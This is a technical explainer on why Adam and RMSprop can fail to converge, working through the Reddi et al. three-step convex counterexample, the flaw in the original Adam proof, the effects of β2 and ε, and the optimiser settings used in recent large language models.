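# Why Adam and RMSprop can fail to converge: exponential averages of squared gradients and a convex counterexample

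## What Adam and RMSprop compute, and what convergence means

Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. It adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and sets the size of each parameter's step according to how large that parameter's recent gradients were. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam*. RMSprop, a simpler relative, comes from unpublished work by Tieleman and Hinton in 2012. Both became standard because they work well in practice, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which first appeared in 2018, that both can settle at the worst available point of a one-parameter problem that ordinary gradient descent solves. Understanding this result requires the exact update rules and some care with the word "converge", which people use for several different outcomes.

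### From stochastic gradient descent to AdaGrad

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its data. The full objective is the average loss over all training examples. Its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, shows which way is uphill, but computing it exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset. Practitioners therefore draw a small random sample, a minibatch, and compute the gradient on that. Write gₜ for the minibatch gradient at step t and xₜ for the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves against the gradient:

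xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ·gₜ

Here αₜ is the step size. A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average but usually differs from it on any given step, so with a constant step size the parameters keep jittering around a minimum. In the usual theory, the step size shrinks as α/√t to damp the jitter. According to Reddi and colleagues, such aggressive decay typically performs poorly in practice.

SGD also uses one step size for every parameter. In a model that reads text, the parameter attached to a rare word gets a nonzero gradient only when a minibatch happens to contain the word, and a step size that suits common words leaves it almost untrained. AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer published in 2011, deals with this by dividing each parameter's step by the root of all its squared gradients so far:

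xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α·gₜ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²)

In AdaGrad, a parameter with few past nonzero gradients has a small sum of squared gradients, so it takes large steps. Kingma and Ba tested this on film reviews, representing each review by which of 10,000 frequent words it contained, so most entries were zero. AdaGrad beat SGD with momentum by a wide margin. SGD with momentum learned faster than AdaGrad on images of handwritten digits, where the inputs are much less sparse.

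The problem is that the sum under the root never falls. If a parameter's gradients have typical size G, the sum after t steps is about tG², and the factor multiplying the gradient is about α/(G√t). This factor falls to a hundredth of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to a thousandth after a million. In deep networks, most parameters get a gradient at nearly every step, so the sum grows quickly. Large gradients from early in training also stay in the sum, even after the parameters have moved to a flatter region.

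### RMSprop and Adam

RMSprop replaces the sum with an exponential moving average, in which each past value's weight shrinks by a fixed factor β2 at every step:

vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ·gₜ / √vₜ

The second-moment estimate v stays near the typical recent squared gradient instead of growing without limit, so the steps don't shrink just because training has run for a long time. The factor αₜ/√vₜ is the effective learning rate. It can only fall or stay level under AdaGrad and under SGD with shrinking steps, but under RMSprop it can rise again after a run of small gradients, and this rise is the source of the convergence problem.

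Adam adds momentum by stepping along an average of recent gradients, which smooths out some of the minibatch noise. Each step updates every parameter separately, as follows.

1. Compute the minibatch gradient gₜ at the current parameters.
2. Update the average of gradients: mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ.
3. Update the average of squared gradients: vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ².
4. Correct both for their start at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β2ᵗ).
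5. Move: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε).

Setting β1 = 0 and leaving out line 4 gives RMSprop. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) warn in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that software packages use the name for several variants, with momentum or with ε in a different place. Here, RMSprop always means Adam with β1 = 0.

Line 4 is the bias correction, needed because both averages start at zero and are too small early on. With β2 = 0.999, the first step gives v₁ = 0.001·g₁². Its square root is about 3% of the gradient's size, so an uncorrected RMSprop step would be about 32 times the step size α. Dividing by 1 − β2ᵗ, which is 0.001 at t = 1, restores the right scale. The correction matters for the first few thousand steps, then fades as β1ᵗ and β2ᵗ go to zero. Theorists often drop it because it doesn't affect where the algorithm ends up in the long run.

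The small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, keeps the denominator away from zero when v is near zero. It has almost no effect when gradients are much larger than ε. When they are much smaller, ε dominates the denominator and the step becomes proportional to the momentum, much as in SGD.

Proofs usually add a sixth line to the algorithm, a projection. The analyst fixes an allowed set, such as the interval from −1 to 1, and whenever a step would land outside it, the algorithm goes to the nearest allowed point instead. For example, a step from 0.95 to 1.2 ends at 1. Real training runs allow every value, so the projection would change nothing. It is useful in proofs because the simplest loss functions are straight lines, which have a lowest point only on a bounded interval.

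Dividing by √v makes the step independent of the gradients' overall scale. If every gradient is multiplied by 100, m and √v both grow a hundredfold, so the step stays the same (ignoring ε). A parameter whose gradients are consistent moves by about α per step, and one whose gradients keep changing sign moves less. A gradient that arrives after a long run of zeros moves the parameter by α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) on that step, about 3.2α at the default settings, whatever the gradient's size. Kingma and Ba count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage because one can estimate in advance how far the parameters could travel in a given number of steps, which makes α easy to choose.

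β2 determines how much of a gradient's size is lost. At β2 = 0, RMSprop divides each gradient by its own absolute value and keeps only the sign. Kingma and Ba show that with β1 = 0 and step sizes shrinking as α/√t, bias-corrected Adam becomes AdaGrad as β2 approaches 1.

### How far back the averages reach

Writing out the recursion for v shows the weight on each past gradient:

vₜ = (1 − β2)·(gₜ² + β2·gₜ₋₁² + β2²·gₜ₋₂² + …)

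The average has an effective window of about 1/(1 − β2) steps. Gradients inside that window carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, and older gradients carry the rest. A gradient's weight has a half-life of ln 2 / ln(1/β2) steps, or roughly 0.7 times the window.

| β2 | Window, in steps | Half-life, in steps | Steps until 1% of the weight is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 |
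| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

The same arithmetic holds for momentum: β1 = 0.9 gives a window of 10 steps and a half-life of 6.6.

These values of β2 behave very differently even though they look close together. Suppose one kind of minibatch appears once every 500 steps. When it reappears, its previous squared gradient still has 61% of its original weight at β2 = 0.999. At β2 = 0.95, less than a hundred-billionth of that weight is left, so the old gradient has practically no effect on v.

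### Regret

The theory of Adam began in online convex optimisation, which is a game in rounds. (A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is convex, and so is a straight slope.) In round t the algorithm picks a point xₜ from the allowed set. Only then does it learn the loss function fₜ, and it pays fₜ(xₜ). The functions can come in any order, including one that an opponent has chosen to do harm. No algorithm can promise a low total loss under those rules, so theorists measure regret, the total loss suffered minus the total loss of the best single fixed point:

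R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x), with both sums running over rounds 1 to T

In the online setting, convergence means that average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows. Suppose every loss is fₜ(x) = x on the interval from −1 to 1, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. An algorithm that stays at +1 does worse than this by 2 in every round, so its average regret stays at 2. An algorithm that reaches −1 within the first 100 rounds and stays there has a total regret of at most 200, so its average regret goes to zero.

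If an algorithm's average regret in the game goes to zero, it also solves the convex problem of training on random minibatches, provided we take the average of its points x₁ to x_T as the answer. Let each fₜ be the loss on a fresh random minibatch, and let F be the full objective, with its minimum at x*. The point xₜ depends only on earlier minibatches, so on average fₜ(xₜ) equals F(xₜ). The best fixed point in hindsight does at least as well as x* on the minibatches that came up, so the expected average regret is at least as large as the expected gap between the average of F(xₜ) and F(x*). Because F is convex, its value at the averaged point is no higher than the average of F(xₜ), so the expected gap between that value and F(x*) also goes to zero.

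The argument covers the average of the points in a run, but people normally keep the last one. It also holds in only one direction. An algorithm with positive average regret on some hand-picked sequence of losses might still do fine on random draws, and showing that it doesn't takes a separate proof.

Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem for Adam is false; Reddi and colleagues found the error in its proof. Kingma and Ba assumed convex losses with bounded gradients, parameters that stay within a bounded region, step sizes that shrink as α/√t, and a momentum rate β1 that decays towards zero and satisfies β1² < √β2. Under these conditions, they claimed that regret grows no faster than √T, which would make average regret shrink to zero at least as fast as 1/√T. Even if true, the theorem would not have applied to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, as Kingma and Ba acknowledged, or to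 the fixed β1 in their published pseudocode.

### Four outcomes that get mixed up

The strongest form of convergence is that the parameters approach the minimiser, the point where the full objective is lowest. SGD is guaranteed to do this on strongly convex problems, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, if its step sizes shrink suitably. We shouldn't expect any of these methods to do it for deep networks. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, cite proofs that both Adam and SGD fail to reach the lowest possible loss in networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit. That failure comes from the shape of the loss surface, so it isn't evidence against Adam in particular.

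Theorems about non-convex problems usually guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the full objective is zero. That point may be a minimum, a saddle or, in principle, a maximum. Many of these theorems bound only the smallest or average gradient norm along the run, so they show that the gradient was small at some step, not necessarily the last. The distinction between a stationary point and a minimum matters less on strongly convex problems, because a small gradient there means the parameters are near the minimiser.

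An algorithm can also get near a stationary point and come no closer, for two reasons. The first is that minibatch noise keeps the parameters moving if the step sizes do not go to zero. Dereich and colleagues cite a proof that neither SGD nor Adam then converges to any point. The remedy is to shrink the steps. The second is that Adam can have an error that shrinking the steps does not remove. One bound that they review, on the size of the gradient, contains a term proportional to √(1 − β2) that does not get smaller with more steps.

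Divergence means that the parameters grow without bound. On a bounded interval, projection prevents this, and a parameter that would have drifted forever stops at an endpoint. This makes the word "converge" confusing, because in the example where Reddi and colleagues write that Adam does not converge, the parameter does settle. It settles at the wrong end of the interval, and the average regret stays above zero.

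### The settings people use

Kingma and Ba recommended α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Google's language model BERT used the same β1 and β2. Developers of large language models have since mostly moved to a smaller β2, which makes v average over far fewer steps. According to the published settings collected by Heilman and Mohanty, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, so v averages over roughly the last 20 steps. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, separately from the gradient update. GPT-3 and Llama 2 capped the overall size of the gradient at 1.0 before passing it to the optimiser.

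Some developers still train this way in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a model of about 120 billion parameters using AdamW with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. The run took roughly a million steps, covering 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in minibatches of about 25 million. A 20-step window is therefore about 500 million tokens, or one fifty-thousandth of the run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the same recipe with a different learning-rate schedule.

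Others have moved most of their parameters to Muon. Muon keeps a momentum average for each weight matrix and rescales it so that the update has roughly equal strength in all directions. It has no second-moment estimate. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an early large-scale use, in which a variant called MuonClip trained a trillion-parameter model. *Motif 3* (2026) names Muon as the primary optimiser throughout training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, compares AdamW with Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based method, on models of several billion parameters. Muon and SOAP both consistently did better than AdamW.

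These runs still use Adam, but for a smaller share of the parameters. DeepSeek's developers used Muon for most of the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They kept AdamW (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻²⁰) for the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and for the output layer and various small parameters such as normalisation weights. The embedding table is the classic example of a layer with rare gradients, since a rare token's row gets a gradient only when that token appears in the input. In their next model, they stopped using Adam for the embeddings and the output layer too, partly to save memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists AdamW only for normalisation weights, biases, scaling factors and other parameters that are not matrices.

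Dereich and colleagues surveyed well-known language models and found that every disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and that the Muon runs still used AdamW to train at least their bias terms. They found no disclosed optimiser for GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini or Claude.

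## A three-step convex problem that sends RMSprop to the worst point

The counterexample of Reddi and colleagues has a single parameter, x, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The losses are straight lines that repeat in a cycle of three steps:

fₜ(x) = C·x at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on

fₜ(x) = −x at every other step

Here C is a fixed number greater than 2. The gradient of a straight line is its slope, so the algorithm receives the gradients C, −1, −1, C, −1, −1 and so on, wherever x is. The large gradient pushes x to the left, and the two small ones push it to the right. The three losses in a cycle add up to (C − 2)·x, which increases with x, so the best fixed choice in the interval is x = −1 and the worst is x = +1.

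Theorem 1 of the paper states that there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. Reddi and colleagues prove it using this problem. They set β1 = 0, which turns Adam into RMSprop, choose β2 = 1/(1 + C²), and let the step size shrink as α/√t. With these settings, x ends up at +1.

### One cycle in numbers

Take C = 3, which makes β2 = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The gradients don't depend on x, so we can work out the second-moment estimate v without knowing where x is. It soon settles into a cycle of its own, with one value for each of the three positions. Heilman and Mohanty give these values in closed form:

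- after the large gradient, v = (C² + β2 + β2²) / (1 + β2 + β2²)
- after the first small gradient, v = (β2·C² + 1 + β2²) / (1 + β2 + β2²)
- after the second small gradient, v = (β2²·C² + 1 + β2) / (1 + β2 + β2²)

Each formula is a weighted average of the last three squared gradients. The weights, from newest to oldest, are 1, β2 and β2², each divided by their sum. Substituting one value of v into the update rule should give the next. For C = 3, the value after the large gradient is 9.11/1.11 = 8.207. The next gradient is −1, so v becomes 0.1 × 8.207 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.721, which agrees with the formula for the first small gradient.

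With these values of v, RMSprop moves x as follows:

| Gradient | v | √v | Movement of x, in units of the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.207 | 2.865 | −1.047 |
| −1 | 1.721 | 1.312 | +0.762 |
| −1 | 1.072 | 1.035 | +0.966 |
| Full cycle | | | +0.681 |

The net movement over one cycle, or drift, is +0.68 step sizes, away from the best point. Plain SGD doesn't divide its gradients by anything, so it moves −3, +1 and +1 step sizes, for a drift of −1, toward the best point.

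The settled values are good approximations from early on, because each cycle multiplies the distance between v and its settled value by β2³ = 0.001. Suppose x starts at +1, v starts at zero and α = 0.5. The first large gradient moves x from 1 to 0.473. The two small ones move it back to 0.743 and then to 1.022, which is outside the interval, so the projection sets x to 1. In the second cycle, x goes from 1 to 0.738, 0.909 and 1 again. This pattern repeats forever, with smaller dips each time as the step size shrinks.

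C hardly affects the drift under the theorem's settings, where β2 = 1/(1 + C²) keeps it between about +0.68 and +0.71 for any C above 2. SGD's drift is −(C − 2), so at C = 100 SGD would move 98 step sizes to the left per cycle, while RMSprop would still move 0.71 to the right. RMSprop divides the large gradient by the square root of v, and v at that step consists mostly of that gradient's square, so almost all of the gradient's size cancels.

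### The proof

Reddi and colleagues prove by induction that x = 1 at the start of every cycle. They use one bound on the leftward step and another on the two rightward steps, rather than the settled values of v. Let t be the step at which the large gradient arrives, and suppose x = 1 at that moment.

**The leftward step.** The large gradient itself adds (1 − β2)·C² to v, and whatever v contained before can only make it bigger. So √v is at least C·√(1 − β2), the C in the gradient cancels, and x moves left by at most

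α / √(t·(1 − β2))

Reddi and colleagues assume that α is smaller than √(1 − β2). This makes the leftward step shorter than 1, so x stays above zero and never reaches the left end of the interval.

**The two rightward steps.** No squared gradient is larger than C², so v never exceeds C² either. When a small gradient arrives, v is therefore at most β2·C² + (1 − β2). The two steps together move x to the right by at least

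α / √(β2·C² + 1 − β2) × (1/√(t+1) + 1/√(t+2))

From the second cycle onwards, t is at least 4, so t + 1 and t + 2 are both smaller than 2t. The two fractions in the brackets then add up to at least 2/√(2t) = √2/√t.

**Making the bounds meet.** With β2 = 1/(1 + C²), the product β2·C² equals 1 − β2. The expression under the first root becomes 2·(1 − β2), its √2 cancels the √2 from the brackets, and the rightward steps add up to at least

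α / √(t·(1 − β2))

This equals the upper limit on the leftward step, so the two rightward steps always make up for the leftward one. The projection stops x at +1 if they overshoot, so x is at +1 again when the next cycle begins.

The published argument has a small gap in the first cycle, because t + 2 is not smaller than 2t when t = 1. Calculating those three steps directly shows that the claim still holds. For C = 3, the leftward step is 1.054α and the rightward steps are 0.541α and 0.558α, which add up to 1.099α. The same calculation works for every C above 2.

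In each cycle, the algorithm's loss is C on the large-gradient step. On each of the other two steps its loss is −x, which is at least −1 because x is at most 1. Its total loss per cycle is therefore at least C − 2. A player who stayed at −1 would have a total loss of 2 − C, so the algorithm's regret is at least 2C − 4 per cycle, and its average regret per step is at least (2C − 4)/3. For C = 3, this lower bound is two thirds, which is also the average regret of a player who stays at +1, the worst single point to stay at.

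### The starting point

The induction assumes that x₁ = 1, the worst point, and shows that the algorithm never escapes. Reddi and colleagues say this loses no generality because we can shift the coordinates until the starting point is at 1, but that shifts the allowed interval too. In effect, whoever designs the problem puts the right-hand end of the interval where the algorithm will start. That is legitimate in the online game, where an opponent picks the losses, but it leaves open whether RMSprop would also go to +1 from another starting point.

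The induction can't settle this because its bounds are loose. It shows only that the rightward steps are at least as long as the leftward one, which keeps x at +1 but doesn't bring it there. The settled drift of +0.68 is a stronger result, and Heilman and Mohanty base their proof on the drift, covering every starting point in the interval. They state their theorem for values of C slightly above 2, but for RMSprop their argument needs only a rightward drift and step sizes that shrink gradually to zero and have an infinite sum. Both conditions hold for C = 3 and β2 = 0.1, so x ends at +1 even if it starts at −1.

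### Why shrinking the step size does not help

In the three-step problem, shrinking the step size slows the drift in the wrong direction but doesn't reverse it, because the step size multiplies all three movements in a cycle by nearly the same number. By step 100, the step sizes within a cycle differ by only about 1%. Shrinking the step size does remove the jitter from minibatch noise, because that noise has no preferred direction.

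The shrinking step size does not stop x on the way, because the sum of α/√t over all steps is infinite, so a drift of 0.68 step sizes per cycle eventually covers any distance. With α = 0.1, x takes roughly 2,000 steps to move from −1 to +1. SGD with the same α takes about 800 steps to move x from +1 to −1. If the step sizes shrank so fast that their sum was finite, x could stop partway, but its stopping point would depend on where it started, not on where the minimum was.

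Reddi and colleagues note that the counterexample also holds with a constant step size. Then x dips about 1.05α below +1 once per cycle, and the dips never get smaller. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also ran the problem with step sizes shrinking as 1/√t and saw the same failure.

### Why SGD and AdaGrad reach the right end

SGD solves this problem because its step sizes never increase. If the step size is α/√t when the large gradient arrives, that gradient moves x left by 3α/√t. The two small gradients follow with slightly smaller step sizes, so together they move x right by less than 2α/√t. Each cycle therefore moves x left by more than α/√t until it reaches −1. After that, the small gradients move x slightly to the right, the large gradient returns it to −1, and these movements shrink with the step size.

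AdaGrad succeeds because its sum of squared gradients never falls. For C = 3, the sum is 9, 10 and 11 after the first three steps. With α = 1, the unprojected movements are −1, +0.316 and +0.302, for a net −0.38. In the second cycle, the sum is 20, 21 and 22, and the net movement is −0.24. Each small gradient is divided by a slightly larger number than the large gradient before it, so the two small steps together never cancel the large one. The sum grows by 11 per cycle, so the net movement in cycle k is about −1/√(11k). These movements add up without limit, so x reaches −1.

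AdaGrad's success shows that dividing by gradient size does not by itself cause the failure. *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2019) supports this with a version of the problem in which large and small gradients arrive at random. If RMSprop could divide by the root of the true expected squared gradient, the denominator would be constant, so the algorithm would be SGD with a different step size and would converge. In the three-step problem with C = 3, the average squared gradient is (9 + 1 + 1)/3 = 11/3, and dividing by its root gives a drift of −0.52. RMSprop with β2 = 0.1 fails because its estimate of this average swings between 1.07 and 8.21 and is highest when the large gradient needs to take effect.

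### Why no fixed ε works on every problem

A big enough ε can repair any one version of this problem, because it makes RMSprop behave much like SGD. Reddi and colleagues put ε inside the root, dividing by √(v + ε). With C = 3 and β2 = 0.1, once the values of v have settled, the iterate drifts right for small ε and left when ε exceeds about 4.1. That threshold is more than four times the square of a small gradient, so an ε of this size does more than prevent division by zero.

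Their Theorem 6 shows that for any ε fixed in advance, there is a problem on which the method fails. In the first of the proof's two parts, they find such a problem for ε = 1. It uses the same slopes, C, −1, −1, with an even smaller β2 of 2/(C²·(1 + C²)). For C = 3, this β2 is 0.022, and the settled drift with ε = 1 is +0.43.

The second part adapts the problem to any other ε by multiplying every slope by √ε. This multiplies v by ε, so the denominator grows by the same factor as the gradient, √ε, and the steps don't change. With ε = 100, for example, the slopes 30, −10, −10 move x just as the slopes 3, −1, −1 do with ε = 1. The rescaling also works if ε is outside the root, as in the published Adam, but the slopes must then be multiplied by ε instead of √ε.

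Heilman and Mohanty show that this failure can occur even when the gradients have a known limit and ε is far above it. They keep the small slopes at −1 and bring C close to 2, so that no slope exceeds 3. At C = 2, the three gradients cancel, so SGD has no drift and any unevenness in the denominator determines which way x moves. However large ε is, the denominator is largest just after the large gradient, so x drifts to the right. A small enough increase in C makes −1 the best point without reversing this drift.

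The failure is milder in this version because the average regret tends to 2(C − 2)/3, which is close to zero when C is close to 2. A larger ε requires a C closer to 2, so ε limits the average regret in these bounded-slope examples, although it can't guarantee convergence.

### Raising β2 while C stays at 3

Theorem 1 pairs each C with a single value of β2. Zhang and colleagues point out that a failure at one setting doesn't show which other settings also fail. For the three-step problem, the formulas for v show which settings fail. The table below gives the movements for C = 3 at several values of β2, in units of the step size and with ε = 0. The drift column uses the unrounded movements.

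| β2 | Large gradient | First small gradient | Second small gradient | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| 0.3 | −1.15 | +0.61 | +0.81 | +0.26 |
| 0.47 | −1.25 | +0.56 | +0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.27 | +0.55 | +0.68 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | −1.54 | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.48 |
| 0.999 | −1.57 | +0.52 | +0.52 | −0.52 |

At β2 = 0, each step depends only on the gradient's sign, so RMSprop takes two equal steps right for every step left and drifts right. As β2 rises, v changes less over the cycle, and the large gradient produces a larger step relative to the other two. The drift changes sign at β2 ≈ 0.472, so RMSprop ends at +1 below that value and at −1 above it. At β2 = 0.999, the drift is almost the −0.52 that a constant denominator would give.

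So RMSprop solves this problem at both commonly used values of β2, 0.95 and 0.999. Huang, Wang and Dong (2018), in *Nostalgic Adam*, describe the three-step example as not representative of real situations. That seems right for C = 3 and β2 = 0.1, since a β2 of 0.1 gives an average that reaches back only about one step, and nobody trains a network that way. But β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1 meet the conditions of Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem, so this one failure is enough to refute the theorem, even though the example is unrealistic.

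A β2 large enough for this problem may be too small for others. The threshold rises towards 1 as C approaches 2 or as the large gradient becomes rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *RMSprop Converges with Proper Hyperparameter*, simulated a version in which the gradient is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise. With C = 3, this is the problem worked through above. With C = 10, RMSprop failed in the simulation when β2 was below 0.955 and converged when it was above 0.956.

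The drift calculation gives the same answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *AdaShift*, derived the settled value of v for a cycle of any length d. If the large gradient arrives at position 1, the value at position i is

v = 1 + (C² − 1)·β2ⁱ⁻¹·(1 − β2)/(1 − β2ᵈ)

When C = d = 10, the total drift over ten steps changes sign at β2 ≈ 0.9554. A large gradient once every ten steps is therefore enough to make RMSprop fail at β2 = 0.95.

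## Why a rare large gradient counts for too little

The algorithm includes a large gradient's square in v before taking the step, so the gradient increases its own divisor and shortens its own step. Afterwards v decays, so the steps on the small gradients that follow get longer until the next large gradient arrives. Both effects reduce the large gradient's influence relative to that of the small gradients.

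We can measure the two effects separately by comparing RMSprop with a hypothetical method that divides each gradient by a constant, the square root of the true average squared gradient. Take the usual β2 = 0.999, with no momentum. Suppose the gradient is 5,000 once every 4,000 steps and −1 on all the others, so the gradients in a cycle sum to +1,001 and x should move left. The table gives the movement over one cycle, once RMSprop's running average has settled into a repeating pattern, in units of the step size. It covers this problem and one with a much shorter gap between large gradients. The net column is calculated from unrounded movements.

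| Large gradient | Divisor | Movement from the large gradient | Movement from all small gradients | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, once in 4,000 steps | constant | −63.2 | +50.6 | −12.7 |
| 5,000, once in 4,000 steps | RMSprop | −31.3 | +80.1 | +48.7 |
| 125, once in 100 steps | constant | −10.0 | +7.9 | −2.1 |
| 125, once in 100 steps | RMSprop | −9.7 | +7.9 | −1.8 |

In the long-gap problem, the large gradient's own contribution to v halves its step compared with a constant divisor. The decay of v then increases the movement from the small gradients by more than half, because √v falls from 160 to about 22 before the next large gradient. The gap is four times the window of 1,000 steps, so almost all of the large gradient's contribution to v has decayed by then. When the gap is a tenth of the window, v falls by only about 10% between large gradients, and RMSprop moves almost as it would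 with a constant divisor.

RMSprop can still move x the wrong way when its averaging window is longer than the gap between large gradients. If the gradient is 100 once every 100 steps and −1 otherwise, the large gradient outweighs the small ones combined by only 1%. With β2 = 0.999, RMSprop shortens the large gradient's step by 2.4%, so x drifts the wrong way by about 0.15 step sizes per cycle.

Reddi and colleagues attribute the failure to how quickly the exponential average discounts past gradients, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between each gradient and its own divisor.

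### Forgetting: the effective learning rate can rise

Reddi and colleagues track how the inverse of the effective learning rate changes from one step to the next:

Γₜ₊₁ = √vₜ₊₁/αₜ₊₁ − √vₜ/αₜ

A negative Γ means that the effective learning rate has gone up, which can happen under RMSprop and Adam but not under AdaGrad or SGD with shrinking steps. With step sizes α/√t, a little algebra shows that Γₜ₊₁ is negative exactly when

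gₜ₊₁² < vₜ·(1 − 1/((1 − β2)(t + 1)))

Once a run is much longer than the window, the bracket is close to 1. Γ is then negative at nearly every step where the squared gradient is below its recent average. This happens all the time in noisy training, so a negative Γ alone doesn't show that a run is failing.

It does, however, break the 2014 convergence proof. The flaw is easiest to see for one parameter without momentum. Let x* be the best fixed point. Squaring the distance to x* after an update and rearranging gives

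gₜ·(xₜ − x*) = (√vₜ/(2αₜ))·[(xₜ − x*)² − (xₜ₊₁ − x*)²] + αₜ·gₜ²/(2√vₜ)

Because the loss is convex, the left side is at least as large as the regret at step t. Summing over all steps therefore bounds the total regret. Each squared distance appears twice in the sum, once with √vₜ/αₜ and once with −√vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁, so collecting terms leaves

½·Σ (xₜ − x*)²·Γₜ

together with a starting term and the sum of the gₜ² terms. Kingma and Ba then replace every squared distance by D², where D is the largest distance possible. If no Γ is negative, this can only increase the sum. The Γs then telescope, which means that neighbouring terms cancel, and what remains is D²·√v_T/(2α_T). That grows like √T, as the theorem requires. But where Γ is negative, putting in a larger distance makes the term more negative, and the result is no longer an upper bound.

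In the three-step problem with C = 3 and β2 = 0.1, Γ is positive when the large gradient arrives, and x is at +1, as far as possible from x* = −1. On the two small gradients Γ is negative, but x is slightly closer to x*, so the negative terms don't quite cancel the positive one. Once the steps are small, the terms add up to about 3.4 per cycle. A correct version of the bound therefore grows in proportion to T, as does the true regret, which is about 2 per cycle.

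Reddi and colleagues also found problems in two of the proof's lemmas. In *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, Akrout and Tweed (2021) showed that one of these lemmas, Lemma 10.4, is false. Their counterexample uses gradients that shrink as 1/√t, and at β1 = β2 = 0 the claimed inequality fails after 30 steps. They also proved a substitute lemma, which has an extra factor that grows like √(log T) and, at β1 = 0.9, covers every β2 from 0.99 up. Although the lemma could be repaired, the assumption about Γ could not, since the theorem that depends on it is false.

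Forgetting is still a standard explanation for the failure to converge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains the counterexamples this way: after a large gradient, v can drop quickly enough to make later updates too large. This covers the second effect in the long-gap problem but omits the first, which is that the large gradient shortens its own step.

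### Correlation: a large gradient enlarges its own divisor

Zhou and colleagues start from the total influence of a single gradient. With momentum, a gradient affects the step on which it arrives and, with fading weight, all later steps. They define its net update factor as the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the effective learning rate of its step:

k(gₜ) = Σ (αᵢ/√vᵢ)·(1 − β1)·β1ⁱ⁻ᵗ, summed over all steps i ≥ t

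Over the whole run, the gradient gₜ moves x by −k(gₜ)·gₜ. In SGD with momentum and a constant step size, the factor k(gₜ) is α for every gradient, so each gradient moves x in proportion to its size. In Adam with β1 = 0, the factor is αₜ/√vₜ.

In a cycle of length d, the settled v peaks at the large gradient and falls at every later position. Without momentum, the factor is therefore smallest for the large gradient and rises through the rest of the cycle. Zhou and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3 that the large gradient also has the smallest factor when β1 is above zero. This is because momentum gives a gradient the most weight on the step when it arrives and less on each later step. For the large gradient, the most weight falls on the lowest effective learning rate in the cycle and the least on the highest, which gives the lowest possible total for those weights and rates.

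In the three-step problem with C = 3, β2 = 0.1 and α = 1, the factors without momentum are 0.35 for the large gradient and 0.76 and 0.97 for the small ones. With momentum at β1 = 0.9, they are 0.67, 0.71 and 0.70. The large gradient's factor is still the smallest, but momentum spreads each gradient's influence over several cycles, which removes most of the difference. The drift is then −0.61, in the right direction.

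The same ordering holds when the gradients arrive at random. In the version that Zhou and colleagues take from Reddi and colleagues, each gradient is independently C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so the average gradient is δ, a small positive number. Lemma 4 states that the expected net update factor is smaller for C than for −1. The published proof uses a Taylor approximation and drops the remainder, but a direct argument avoids this. If the current gradient changes from −1 to C while all the others, past and future, stay fixed, every value of v from this step onwards goes up, so every term in k goes down. Since the other gradients are independent of the current one, the expected factor goes down too.

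Zhou and colleagues call this correlation the fundamental cause of non-convergence. To look for it in practice, they trained a small network on the MNIST images of handwritten digits and recorded the gradients of its second hidden layer over the last ten epochs. Gradients from different steps were practically uncorrelated, but the average correlation between the squared gradient and v was 0.436.

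This number depends more on β2 than on the network. If squared gradients are independent from step to step and their distribution stays the same, their correlation with v is exactly √(1 − β2²), whatever the distribution. That gives 0.436 at β2 = 0.9 and 0.045 at β2 = 0.999. The measured value matches the first, which suggests that the measurement used β2 = 0.9. The measurement confirms that the correlation exists in real training, as it must, but the correlation would be much weaker at the usual settings.

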